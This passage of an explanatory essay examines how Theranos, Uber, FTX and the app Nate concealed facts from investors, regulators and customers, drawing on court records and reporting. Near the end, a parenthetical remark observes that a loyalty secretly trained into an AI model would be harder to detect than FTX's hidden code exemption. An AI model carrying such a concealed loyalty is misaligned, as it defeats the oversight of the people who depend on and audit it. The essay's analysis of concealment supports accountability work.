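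Theranos worded some claims more carefully, saying what it could do rather than what it was doing. When Parloff asked that autumn how many tests it had actually been running in June 2014, it replied that it "could perform hundreds". Holmes said on television that every test Theranos offered "can run" on its own device, though by then the laboratory was using the device for none of them. Balwani texted her that he was worried about one of her public statements. According to Sen, she was still arguing about the word "can" with the director Nathan Fielder in the 2026 documentary *You Can See Everything*.

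### The gap between two regulators

Two federal agencies shared responsibility for Theranos's tests. The FDA reviews medical devices, such as an analyser that a manufacturer wants to sell to hospitals. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees the laboratories that test patients' samples. Its inspectors check things like quality control but do not approve the design of a machine.

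A laboratory can also develop a test for its own use, and the FDA had historically chosen not to require approval for these laboratory-developed tests. This is sensible when, for example, a hospital adapts a test for a rare disease. Theranos argued that its tests qualified because it used its analysers only in its own laboratories and sold none. If so, the FDA did not have to examine the Edison before Theranos used it on patients, and CMS would see it only if inspectors came across it in the laboratory.

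In 2011, Walgreens executives warned Holmes and Balwani that Theranos might need FDA approval to put miniLabs in stores. The next year, the companies agreed that Theranos would at first test customers' blood in central laboratories instead. This dealt with the legal concern for a while, but it also meant nobody in a Walgreens store could see which machine did the testing.

According to the SEC, FDA officials told Holmes in meetings and letters in late 2013 and 2014 that, contrary to Theranos's argument, its tests were not laboratory-developed tests and the company needed approval. She agreed to submit the technology for review but kept telling investors that Theranos was seeking approval voluntarily, because it was the "gold standard".

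### What inspectors saw in 2013 and 2015

The Department of Justice wrote that when inspectors visited the laboratory in 2013, Holmes had them follow a route that passed only commercial machines. The Walgreens executives who toured Theranos that summer had seen rows of miniLabs and heard nothing about the commercial machines. If the two groups had compared what they saw, they would have realised that Theranos had shown them different equipment.

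Cheung testified that regulators received results from conventional methods and not from the Edison, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. Mark Pandori, a later laboratory director, testified that Theranos used other companies' machines for proficiency testing, even for tests it ran for patients on its own devices, according to the amended appeal opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026). The proficiency scores for those tests therefore did not measure the accuracy of Theranos's devices.

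In August and September 2015, the FDA and CMS inspected Theranos unannounced. Cheung, a former employee, had already complained to CMS, so its inspectors had her account of where to look. During the inspections, Holmes and Balwani texted each other that things were going badly and that they should pray.

An FDA official concluded that the nanotainer, the tiny tube in which Theranos collected fingertip blood, was a medical device that the agency had not cleared. CMS inspectors found that both the Edison and the altered commercial machines had failed quality-control checks, and that Theranos had reported results to patients after such failures. In a 121-page report in January 2016, CMS concluded that the laboratory's deficiencies put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy".

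Holmes hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to respond. He told her that the Edison's prostate test, which should detect something only in men, was producing results for women. She blamed poor laboratory practice, but Das came to believe that the devices had never worked, and found the Edison "unsuitable for clinical use". In March 2016 Theranos voided all of the 50,000 to 60,000 results that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015.

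Theranos eventually voided or corrected close to one million tests, according to MedCity News. Only about 5 or 6 percent of these were Edison results, so most of the others probably came from commercial machines, some of which Theranos had altered. Secretly switching to other companies' machines had not solved its accuracy problem.

Theranos shut its clinical laboratory towards the end of 2016. The next year it promised to keep the laboratory closed for two years or more, and in 2018 the company dissolved. In March 2018 the SEC charged Holmes, Balwani and Theranos with fraud. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). She paid a $500,000 penalty, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up her voting control and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director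 of a public company. Balwani did not settle, and the criminal courts were left to decide whether fraud could be proved.

### Trade secrets as a defence

Holmes's trial began on 31 August 2021. Prosecutors alleged that she and Balwani had lied to investors about what the technology could do, the company's finances, the demonstrations, its dealings with Walgreens and the military, its use of commercial machines, and endorsements from drug companies. Her explanation about trade secrets mainly concerned the commercial machines.

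Elizabeth Holmes testified that lawyers had advised keeping the altered analysers secret so that Theranos could profit from its invention, according to Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* (2021). "If we disclosed that information, we would lose trade secret protection," she told the jury, as quoted in Good Morning America's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial*. Siemens, which made some of the machines, had more engineers and could have copied the idea. Fierce Biotech reports that she said Theranos had told only the FDA about the alterations, not Walgreens or investors.

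Even if the alterations were worth hiding from Siemens, Theranos could have told Walgreens, which did not make analysers. A company does not lose a trade secret by telling a partner who has agreed to keep it confidential. Theranos already had visitors sign nondisclosure agreements, and Holmes's disclosure to the FDA shows that she knew how to share the information safely.

Holmes's private messages don't help her either. In 2015, before the Journal's article, Balwani texted her that they should consider revealing their large conventional laboratory, because "[t]his will shock people". He was worried about how the public would react, which suggests that he did not see the laboratory's existence mainly as a secret to keep from Siemens.

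At the start of the trial, a prosecutor told jurors that Holmes had promised Walgreens miniature analysers and then secretly used "the big, clunky third-party machines", GDN Online reports. The government's best evidence, though, was her own statements. She told PFM that Theranos made its own laboratory machines. A wish to protect an invention might explain why she refused to discuss the machines, but not why she made that claim. Prosecutors also showed that she had ignored attorneys who warned her that claims on the company's website needed evidence.

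Holmes also argued that she had believed in the technology. In February 2010 Ian Gibbons, a Theranos scientist, wrote that essentially all of the general chemistry tests on a list Holmes had sent him were possible on the proposed 4.0 device. This is evidence of optimism inside the company, but Gibbons was describing a machine that Theranos had yet to build, whereas Holmes told investors in 2014 that the miniLab was already testing patients.

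### The verdicts, sentences and appeals

Holmes and Balwani had separate trials with separate juries, and the results differed.

| Counts | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3–5 | Fraud on three investors who bought shares in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| 6–8 | Fraud on PFM, RDV Corporation and Mosley, who invested in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
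| 9 | Fraud on a patient | Dismissed during trial | Guilty |
| 10–12 | Fraud on patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

Holmes's acquittals do not mean that the jury thought the tests were accurate. Jurors had to decide whether prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that she schemed to defraud patients, and they gave no reasons. Balwani ran the laboratory, and prosecutors had evidence linking him to the delivery of wrong results and the purchase of advertisements. Some of the late-2013 investors had first put money into Theranos in 2006, which may have made it harder to tell what persuaded them to invest again.

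The trial judge, Edward Davila, sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison, a little over 11 years, and Balwani to 155 months. He calculated investors' losses at $120 million for sentencing, and later ordered the two to repay $452 million between them. Holmes entered prison in May 2023.

On appeal, Holmes mainly challenged rulings on evidence, including Das's testimony and the CMS report, and did not ask the court to accept her trade-secret explanation. In February 2025 the appeals court agreed that Das and some other former employees had at times given expert opinions without the checks that the rules require. But it held that any error was harmless, given the other evidence, and upheld the convictions and sentences. It later refused to rehear her case, and no judge asked for a vote on whether a larger panel should. Her only remaining appeal was to the Supreme Court, according to ABC7 News'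 *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*. The appeals court denied Balwani's request for a rehearing in December 2025, and he appears to have petitioned the Supreme Court the following May.

Holmes was still serving her sentence in late 2026. Officials had reportedly approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

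### How far the verdict rejects the trade-secret explanation

Pitt, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote after the verdict that the trial had shown much of Theranos's secrecy to be "simply a measure of deceit". The evidence supports that view, but the jury did not have to accept it to reach its verdict.

Holmes was convicted on four counts, and each investor in those counts had been told at least one lie that protecting trade secrets could not explain. PFM was told of $200 million in revenue that did not exist. RDV and Mosley received the reports with the false logos. A juror could have believed everything Holmes said about Siemens and still voted to convict her on all four counts. The appeals court similarly found that Das's testimony that the Edison was unreliable was not essential to proving that Holmes had lied about money, the military or the drug companies.

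Her explanation also mostly concerned Walgreens, and none of the individual fraud counts named Walgreens as the victim, though Davila later included it among those to be repaid. So no court had to decide whether the altered analysers were a trade secret, or whether Theranos had a right to hide them from its largest retail partner.

The verdict establishes that a trade secret did not entitle Holmes to make false statements to investors, but it leaves companies free to refuse to answer questions. If Holmes had told PFM only that she could not discuss which machines her laboratory used, prosecutors would have had a weaker case on that point. PFM would also have known that she was withholding information, and might not have invested.

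## How Uber used a nondisclosure agreement to hide a data breach

In the autumn of 2016, two hackers copied about 57 million records on Uber's customers and drivers. For a year, Uber hid the breach from those people and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which was investigating the company's data security at the time.

A jury later convicted Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). Uber had already admitted the main facts in its July 2022 *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice. Most of the story is therefore proved or admitted, but a few details come only from the charges.

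### A second breach during an investigation of the first

The FTC's investigation began with an earlier breach. An Uber employee had accidentally made code public on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it contained a key to data that Uber stored on Amazon's servers. In 2014 an intruder found the key and could match about 50,000 drivers' names to their licence numbers. Uber reported that breach to the drivers, the FTC and state attorneys general.

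In May 2015 the FTC sent Uber written questions about any unauthorised access to its systems or to personal information. The questions covered January 2014 until Uber had fully complied, so they also applied to breaches that had not happened yet.

Uber had hired Sullivan the month before. He had prosecuted computer crime for the federal government and then run security at Facebook. He helped prepare Uber's answers to the FTC, and on 4 November 2016 he testified under oath about the 2014 breach and the encryption of Uber's backups. Ten days later he received an email from a stranger who claimed to have found a "major vulnerability" and to have copied Uber's database.

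The hackers had used stolen login details to enter Uber's private GitHub account, where they found another Amazon key in the code and used it to download an unencrypted backup. Sullivan's team shut the hackers out within hours of hearing from them and confirmed the theft within about a day. The stolen records belonged to 50 million customers and 7 million drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup* (2023). They included about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

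### The bounty and the false statement

The hackers demanded a six-figure sum. Uber paid it through its bug bounty programme, which rewarded outside researchers for reporting weaknesses in its systems. The programme's published policy invited people to report that they had got into a server, but described using an Amazon key to "dump user info" as "[n]ot cool".

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin. According to Sullivan's lawyers, Uber's public bug bounty programme had paid a little over $345,000 for more than 160 flaws in its first 100 days, or roughly $2,000 each. The size of the payment doesn't prove that it was a ransom, because a serious flaw deserves a bigger reward. But the hackers had demanded money to delete the data, and they collected it in December 2016, before Uber knew who they were or had any assurance that the data was gone.

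Uber's usual terms let researchers publicise a flaw once the company had fixed it. Sullivan instead had the two hackers sign a nondisclosure agreement that forbade them from ever revealing the hack. He had drafted it with a lawyer assigned to his team, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The agreement described the hack as "research" and falsely stated that the hackers "did not take or store any data". Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer For Uber Charged With Obstruction Of Justice* that when an employee asked about this statement, Sullivan insisted on keeping it. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms. Uber's staff tracked them down in January 2017 and had them sign again in their real names, but did not remove the false statement.

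Uber and the hackers both knew about the theft, so the agreement's false claim that no data had been taken could mislead only someone who read it later without knowing about the theft, such as an auditor or an FTC lawyer. Uber also got the hackers to agree to delete the data, which did help its customers, but that promise would have worked just as well in a contract that acknowledged the theft.

### Who knew

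Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out" and that the story outside the security group was to be that "this investigation does not exist", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

An FBI affidavit attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020) alleges that the team recorded its progress in a shared log. One entry noted that "Joe was just deposed on this specific topic", so the team saw the connection with the FTC almost at once. According to the affidavit, Sullivan told the team to share news of the breach with other employees only if they needed to know, and the log included guidance on how to justify the sweeping security changes so that engineers elsewhere in the company could help repair the damage without learning about the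 theft.

Sullivan quickly told Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, about the breach, and the complaint quotes a text message in which Kalanick discussed treating it as a bug bounty. "[R]esources can be flexible in order to put this to bed," he wrote, according to WGBH's *Former Uber Executive Charged With Paying Hush Money To Conceal Massive Breach* (2020), and he said they needed to "document this very tightly". He could have meant keeping careful records of a legitimate payment or creating a paper trail to make a ransom look like one.

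Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* reports that the trial judge, William Orrick, called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" at Sullivan's sentencing and asked why he had not been charged, but that the prosecutor declined to say. Orrick's remark is not a finding of guilt, since Kalanick was not on trial and never appeared in court to answer it.

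Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, but McKeown writes that Sullivan told other employees he had. An employee who wondered whether the legal department should know would therefore have heard that it already did.

Meanwhile, Uber's lawyers kept writing to the FTC. In December 2016, one of them sent Sullivan draft answers saying that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The hackers had just stolen an unencrypted backup made after that date. Sullivan did not correct the draft and replied that Uber could present "a pretty compelling narrative". The following April, he received a draft letter asking the FTC to close its investigation and replied, "Letter looks ok to me. Thanks."

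The FTC refused to close the case, but in August 2017 it announced a proposed settlement. Its complaint accused Uber of storing sensitive data unencrypted until about March 2015. At least one unencrypted backup had remained until about November 2016, so the agency was about to settle based on a date that was wrong by some 20 months.

### What the new chief executive heard

Kalanick stepped down in June 2017, and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him in August. In September Sullivan had to brief Khosrowshahi on the breach, and asked his team for a summary. They wrote in their draft that the intruder had reached "potentially all rider and driver data in plaintext" and still had Uber's data when he first wrote to the company. In his version, Sullivan mentioned only "some rider and driver data" and left out that the hackers had taken it. He also falsely claimed that Uber had refused to pay until the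 hacker signed in his real name. Uber had paid first and identified the hackers afterwards.

His lawyers said the payment surfaced by chance in an internal investigation of Kalanick. Khosrowshahi's managers then investigated further. On 21 November 2017, Uber fired Sullivan and the lawyer assigned to his team, and disclosed the breach to the public and the FTC. The FTC withdrew from the settlement and negotiated a stricter one that required Uber to report future breaches to it. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

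Uber disclosed the breach only after Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Travis Kalanick as chief executive. Kalanick had approved the payment to the hackers and had little reason to revisit it. Khosrowshahi could blame the breach on his predecessor's team and had a lot to lose by joining the cover-up. At Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes controlled the votes, so nobody could have replaced her without her consent.

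### The verdict and the appeals

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in August 2020 with obstructing a federal agency's proceeding and with misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it from the authorities. They later added three counts of wire fraud but dropped them before trial. In October 2022, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him of both remaining charges. The case was probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

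Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Orrick gave Sullivan three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The judge said he was being lenient because the case was the first of its kind, and that the next such defendant would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis".

The appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, so the convictions stand (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

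### Sullivan's defence

Sullivan's lawyers argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026) that he had been convicted of "the crime of doing his job". They said that he resolved a security incident through an established programme with the chief executive's approval, that his team documented it meticulously, and that the hackers spread no user data. They also said that Uber's in-house lawyers were responsible for deciding what to tell the FTC, and that 31 other employees knew about the incident, including two lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC case.

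That last claim contradicts Uber's admission that the lawyers working on the FTC investigation were unaware of the breach. Uber had an interest in making that admission, which was part of a deal that spared it from prosecution. Even if one of those lawyers did know, Sullivan still approved statements to the FTC that he had reason to know were false.

Neither Sullivan nor the government disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach, and a person who wilfully causes someone else to break such a duty can be guilty too. The appeals court therefore did not decide whether Sullivan personally had that duty. In the judges' view, the jury could not realistically have found that Sullivan hid the breach to influence the FTC without also finding that he caused Uber to hide it. Sullivan had told Kalanick about the breach, but this did not help his case.

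Sullivan used the bug bounty argument against his other conviction, for concealing a felony. Federal law makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and take information from it. Sullivan argued that the nondisclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony for him to conceal. McKeown answered that the hackers needed permission when they got in, and that their conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". Otherwise hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on immunity as part of the deal. A company could also retroactively withdraw an honest researcher's permission, making legitimate work a crime. That second risk gives security researchers, many of whom sympathised with Sullivan, a good reason to prefer the court's rule to his.

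Sullivan also said he had believed the nondisclosure agreement made the hackers' access legal. The court pointed out that he still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email a year later, and that an agreement meant to legalise the download would have mentioned it.

In his petition to the Supreme Court, he argued more narrowly that the judge should have explicitly told jurors to look for a "nexus", or link, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026) agreed that the law requires such a link, but argued that the jury instructions had already conveyed this requirement and that the evidence of a link was overwhelming anyway.

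The outcome for Uber's customers is better evidence for the defence. Sullivan's spokesman said that probably nobody would have identified the hackers without the team's work, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber security chief accused of covering up hacking* (2020). At sentencing, Orrick called the effort "very successful" because "the breach was bottled up". Sullivan's lawyers read this as a rejection of the cover-up theory, while the government says Orrick was merely observing that the cover-up had worked. But even if the payment protected customers, the silence could still have obstructed the FTC. Uber could have paid the hackers, made sure they deleted the data, and told the FTC the same week.

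The hackers later broke into Lynda.com, an online-learning company, and tried to extort money from it too. Uber might have prevented this by reporting its own breach to the police early, though it didn't know the hackers' names until January 2017.

### When the security team does the hiding

A security team has good reason to keep a break-in quiet at first, because other attackers could use the same hole. At Uber that reason lasted a few hours, until the team had changed the keys and passwords. Secrecy after that did nothing to protect the company's systems. It also meant that drivers whose licence numbers had been stolen didn't know to watch for identity theft, and Uber offered them free credit monitoring a year late.

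Uber's breach was easier to hide than the flaws in Theranos's Edison, which kept failing in front of new technicians. The theft was over by the time Sullivan heard of it, and passengers and employees would not discover it from later rides. A small group could keep the secret, and that group was the one Uber relied on to investigate break-ins. Outsiders depended on Uber to tell them, as they do when AI companies delay disclosing incidents. Sullivan's expertise made this worse, because the lawyers writing to the FTC treated his approval of a draft as a check on its accuracy.

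Many of Sullivan's peers thought the prosecution was unfair. Judge Orrick received 186 letters supporting Sullivan, including at least one signed by more than 50 security chiefs, and some of the writers feared going to prison for similar decisions. Orrick doubted that they understood the facts. Sullivan told the court that he should have fought for transparency and would have done many things differently, including demanding that the in-house lawyer involved consult a second one.

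## How FTX and Nate hid facts in software that few could see

Sullivan's lawyers counted 31 other Uber employees who knew about the data breach. Hiding the arrangement that ruined the cryptocurrency exchange FTX took far fewer people, because the arrangement relied on a few changes to the exchange's code. The code let one customer, a trading firm called Alameda Research, spend other customers' deposits. Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both companies.

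A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the appeals court opinion upholding the verdict, Judge Barrington Parker (2026) recounts much of the trial testimony. Appeals courts describe the evidence in the light most favourable to the government after a conviction, but Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried "does not meaningfully contest" most of it.

The shopping app Nate is a smaller case. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI completed users' purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. No court has found fraud in the case.

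### The exemption in FTX's code

FTX let customers trade with borrowed money. Suppose a customer deposits $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 40 percent, the bitcoin is worth $120 and the customer still owes $100, so only $20 of the deposit is left. An exchange has to sell the bitcoin around this point, before the losses exceed the deposit and someone else has to bear them. FTX's software did this automatically, through a feature called auto-liquidation. NBC10 Boston compares it to a margin call in traditional finance, in which a broker demands more money from a customer whose trades have gone badly.

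Alameda did not have to follow the same rules. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried built "special privileges" into the code that let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts. They also gave it a $65 billion line of credit. According to Entrepreneur, John Ray, who took over FTX when it went bankrupt, wrote in a court declaration that FTX had also secretly exempted Alameda from parts of auto-liquidation. According to CryptoPotato, a later report by Ray's team said that Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, changed the code to allow the unlimited withdrawals, and alleged that he changed it again a week later to give Alameda an exemption. Wang and Singh may both have worked on the code.

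Suppose nine customers and Alameda each deposit $100, so the exchange holds $1,000. Alameda then uses these privileges to withdraw $600, which leaves its balance at minus $500 and the exchange with $400. The nine customers still see balances of $100 each, or $900 in total. Any four of them can withdraw their money, but the fifth gets nothing. Until then, no customer can discover the shortfall by checking an account or making a small withdrawal.

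Wang testified that some of the money customers thought they had deposited with FTX "went into Alameda's bank account instead".

Alameda was FTX's main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. This gave Bankman-Fried an ordinary business reason to give it credit, but doesn't explain the size of the credit line. In 2022 all of FTX's customers together traded $10 billion to $15 billion a day, and Alameda could borrow more than four times that. By June of that year, Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by only about $10 billion.

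### Who knew

At an ordinary bank, a customer who wanted to overdraw an account by billions would need a loan officer to approve it and other staff to record it and watch the risk, and any of them might object. At FTX, once someone had changed the code, the software allowed Alameda's withdrawals without further approval. An employee who looked up any other customer's account would have seen the normal rules applied. To find Alameda's exemption, an engineer would have needed access to the right part of the code and a reason to read it.

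Parker does not say in the opinion how many people knew. The testimony centres on Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried had told her to repay Alameda's lenders with FTX customers' money. Bankman-Fried disputed how much he knew, and said he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda's balance was minus $8 billion. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had been "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion. Both amounts were far below the $65 billion limit, so the limit never stopped Alameda from taking more.

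FTX's lawyers drafted many of the documents for the arrangement without knowing its purpose. They structured loans from Alameda to Bankman-Fried, but he admitted he had not told them the money came from FTX's customers. They also wrote the terms of service, and he could not recall discussing any particular provision with them. Can Sun, the general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried eventually asked him for legal justifications for the missing funds. Sun told him the facts did not support any theory Sun could think of, and Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all".

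Christian Drappi, an Alameda software engineer, testified about a secretly recorded meeting where Ellison told employees that the firm had been repaying its loans with FTX customers' deposits. When someone asked who had decided this, she said Sam had.

Friendship and shared guilt seem to have kept these people quiet. In Parker's account, nobody silenced them with a nondisclosure agreement or a claim about trade secrets, whereas Theranos needed contracts and lawyers to keep people quiet. Wang was an old friend and university roommate of Bankman-Fried. Ellison said she had committed crimes with Bankman-Fried, so she would have incriminated herself by reporting him. Singh wanted to resign when he realised he was taking part in "something heinously criminal", but he had also signed blank cheques that helped hide the source of political donations.

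### What FTX told everyone else

Bankman-Fried told the public in interviews and on Twitter that customers' money was safe and that FTX did not invest it. As customers rushed to withdraw money in November 2022, he tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." Wang testified that FTX did not have enough to pay them. Bankman-Fried said he had believed the tweet because Alameda was still worth about $10 billion, and that he deleted it when the market fell and Alameda lost almost all of that value.

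Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to send a lender a false balance sheet that made Alameda look richer than it was. Singh said he had him backdate and falsify FTX's revenue figures. An auditor relying on these documents could have reached the wrong conclusion even after checking every sum.

Ray found no independent governance between FTX and Alameda, so there were no directors without a stake in Alameda to ask why FTX was lending it so much. Theranos at least had directors who could have asked to see its laboratory records. Bankman-Fried owned 90 percent of Alameda and Wang owned the rest, while outside investors had put money into FTX. Moving money from FTX to Alameda could therefore benefit the two men at those investors' expense. Axios' *Bankrupt FTX’s new chief describes “unprecedented” failure of corporate controls* (2022) summarised Ray's declaration as describing a group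 of companies run with "seemingly zero governance". Ray, who had handled Enron's bankruptcy, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", Fortune (2022) reported.

FTX also kept few records of its decisions. Ray wrote that Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that automatically deleted messages, and encouraged employees to do the same. Managers approved payments by posting emojis in an online chat. Companies can have good reasons to delete old messages, such as privacy and storage costs, and FTX's lawyers were involved in its retention policies. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ruled that Bankman-Fried could tell the jury about their role. But an auditor checking who had approved a transfer, and why, might have found the conversation deleted.

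Ray's team could reconstruct the code more easily than the conversations. After reviewing more than a million documents and interviewing 19 former employees, the team could describe two code changes that Singh had made a week apart.

Some of the confusion at FTX was probably real. Ray's team found that Alameda "often had difficulty understanding what its positions were", according to The Block, and that executives had joked about losing track of millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2023). This partly supports Bankman-Fried's testimony that his biggest mistake was not having a team to manage risk. But poor bookkeeping does not explain why he had Ellison send a lender a false balance sheet. Ray's team also accused the small group in charge of having "stifled dissent", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Collapsed Due to 'Hubris, Incompetence, and Greed,' Says First Debtors'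 Report*. As the new managers, Ray's team had an interest in blaming the old ones, but sworn testimony supports the team's main findings about Alameda.

### The collapse, the verdict and the appeals

FTX collapsed without anyone outside the company reading its code. On 2 November 2022, a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and worried customers began withdrawing their money. Within days FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

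Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried that December. A jury convicted him on all seven counts after a four-week trial. In 2024, Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied under oath.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried mainly argued that Kaplan should have let him present more evidence that FTX and Alameda had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. Some of his investments did become very profitable. But the Supreme Court had ruled in another case in 2025 that someone can commit fraud without intending the victim to lose money overall. Parker agreed with Kaplan that Bankman-Fried defrauded FTX's customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely believed he would return it. According to Molly White's newsletter, Judge Maria Araújo Kahn had said at the hearing that his false statements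 concerned liquidity, meaning whether FTX had the money available, rather than whether it was solvent.

The appeals court upheld the convictions on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He had asked Kaplan for a new trial, then tried to withdraw the request because he did not expect a fair hearing, and Kaplan denied it. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and the forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. That request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

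### Nate's automation rate

Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A user buying sneakers from an online shop was supposed to tap once, and Nate's AI would choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and place the order. Many shops lay out their pages differently, so the software had to find the right buttons in each shop without triggering the shop's defences against bots, as The Information explained in a 2022 article quoted by Gizmodo.

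In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. According to the SEC's (2025) civil complaint against him, he replied that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time for a broad range of users, and more than 99 percent of the time for the shops and customers Nate was targeting. Within five weeks, that fund and another had each invested $4 million. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually every order by hand.

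Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021, after telling investors that its neural networks could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". That month, an employee on the automation team confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The SEC says Saniger raised over $42 million in total and sold another $3 million of his own shares. Gizmodo reports that Nate raised more than $50 million.

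Saniger allegedly had engineers stand by during investor demonstrations to complete the purchases, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly handle any orders those people placed later. Theranos had made similar preparations when investors came to see its blood analyser. An investor who tried Nate's app would have received the right product, and had no obvious way to tell whether a person or the software had placed the order.

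Nate also showed the figures on an internal "automation rate dashboard". Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and gave false reasons, including that the data was a "trade secret", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The office's summary of the indictment says that he hid the truth from most employees, but it doesn't say how many could open the dashboard. The SEC adds that he told the automation engineers not to report on the AI's progress to anyone else at the company. Engineering leads told Saniger at various times that they had not yet built a working AI.

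If the allegations are true, Saniger gave investors a number when they asked for one and hid only the failure rate that would have contradicted it. A failure rate can be a trade secret, but this selective disclosure would mean he wasn't just protecting it from outsiders in general.

Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center knew that people were placing Nate's orders, but they may not have known that anything was wrong. Saniger told investors that humans handled only "edge cases" in which the AI failed. A contractor who saw only the orders sent to the call center could not tell whether those were the rare exceptions or every order Nate received.

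In June 2022 The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. Saniger then failed to raise another round of funding. He dissolved the company in January 2023, and investors lost nearly all of their investment.

Prosecutors charged him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He is presumed innocent, and he did not respond to a request for comment when the charges became public, according to TechBriefly (2025). As of early December 2026, he appears not to have entered a plea, stood trial or given a detailed public defence.

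Parts of the government's account could help Saniger. Nate bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so he may have sincerely expected it to work. From the autumn of 2021, simpler automated bots also completed a significant share of purchases. But prosecutors say he had told investors that Nate did not use bots, and he answered the fund's question about automation more than a year before the bots existed. If a jury finds that he knowingly lied to get investors' money, his hopes for the technology probably won't be a defense, for much the same reason that Bankman-Fried's plan to repay customers was not.

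### What an outsider would have had to inspect

Nate allegedly used the usual secrecy measures to hide the facts: restricted access, orders not to talk and an appeal to trade secrets. FTX hid a much larger fact with almost none of these. Its security was so loose that an unsecured group email account gave access to the keys to its digital assets. A company can therefore conceal fraud without strict secrecy rules or nondisclosure agreements if the very few people who understand the relevant part of its software are willing to lie about it.

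An outsider could have discovered FTX's exemption by reading the code that checked withdrawals and looking for accounts that the normal rules did not cover. FTX would have had to grant access to that code, and the reviewer would have needed to make sure that it was the version the exchange actually ran. (A loyalty that someone had secretly trained into an AI model would be harder still to find, because nobody can read a model's weights like ordinary code.)

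Checking the money would have been simpler, but an auditor could still have missed the shortfall. In the example with ten customers, all ten balances add up to $400, exactly what the exchange holds, because Alameda's minus $500 cancels $500 of the $900 owed to the others. An auditor would have to leave Alameda out, compare the $900 with the $400 available to pay it, and count the coins and cash directly instead of trusting FTX's own records. Ray found that FTX had not even done daily reconciliation of its positions on the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency transactions.

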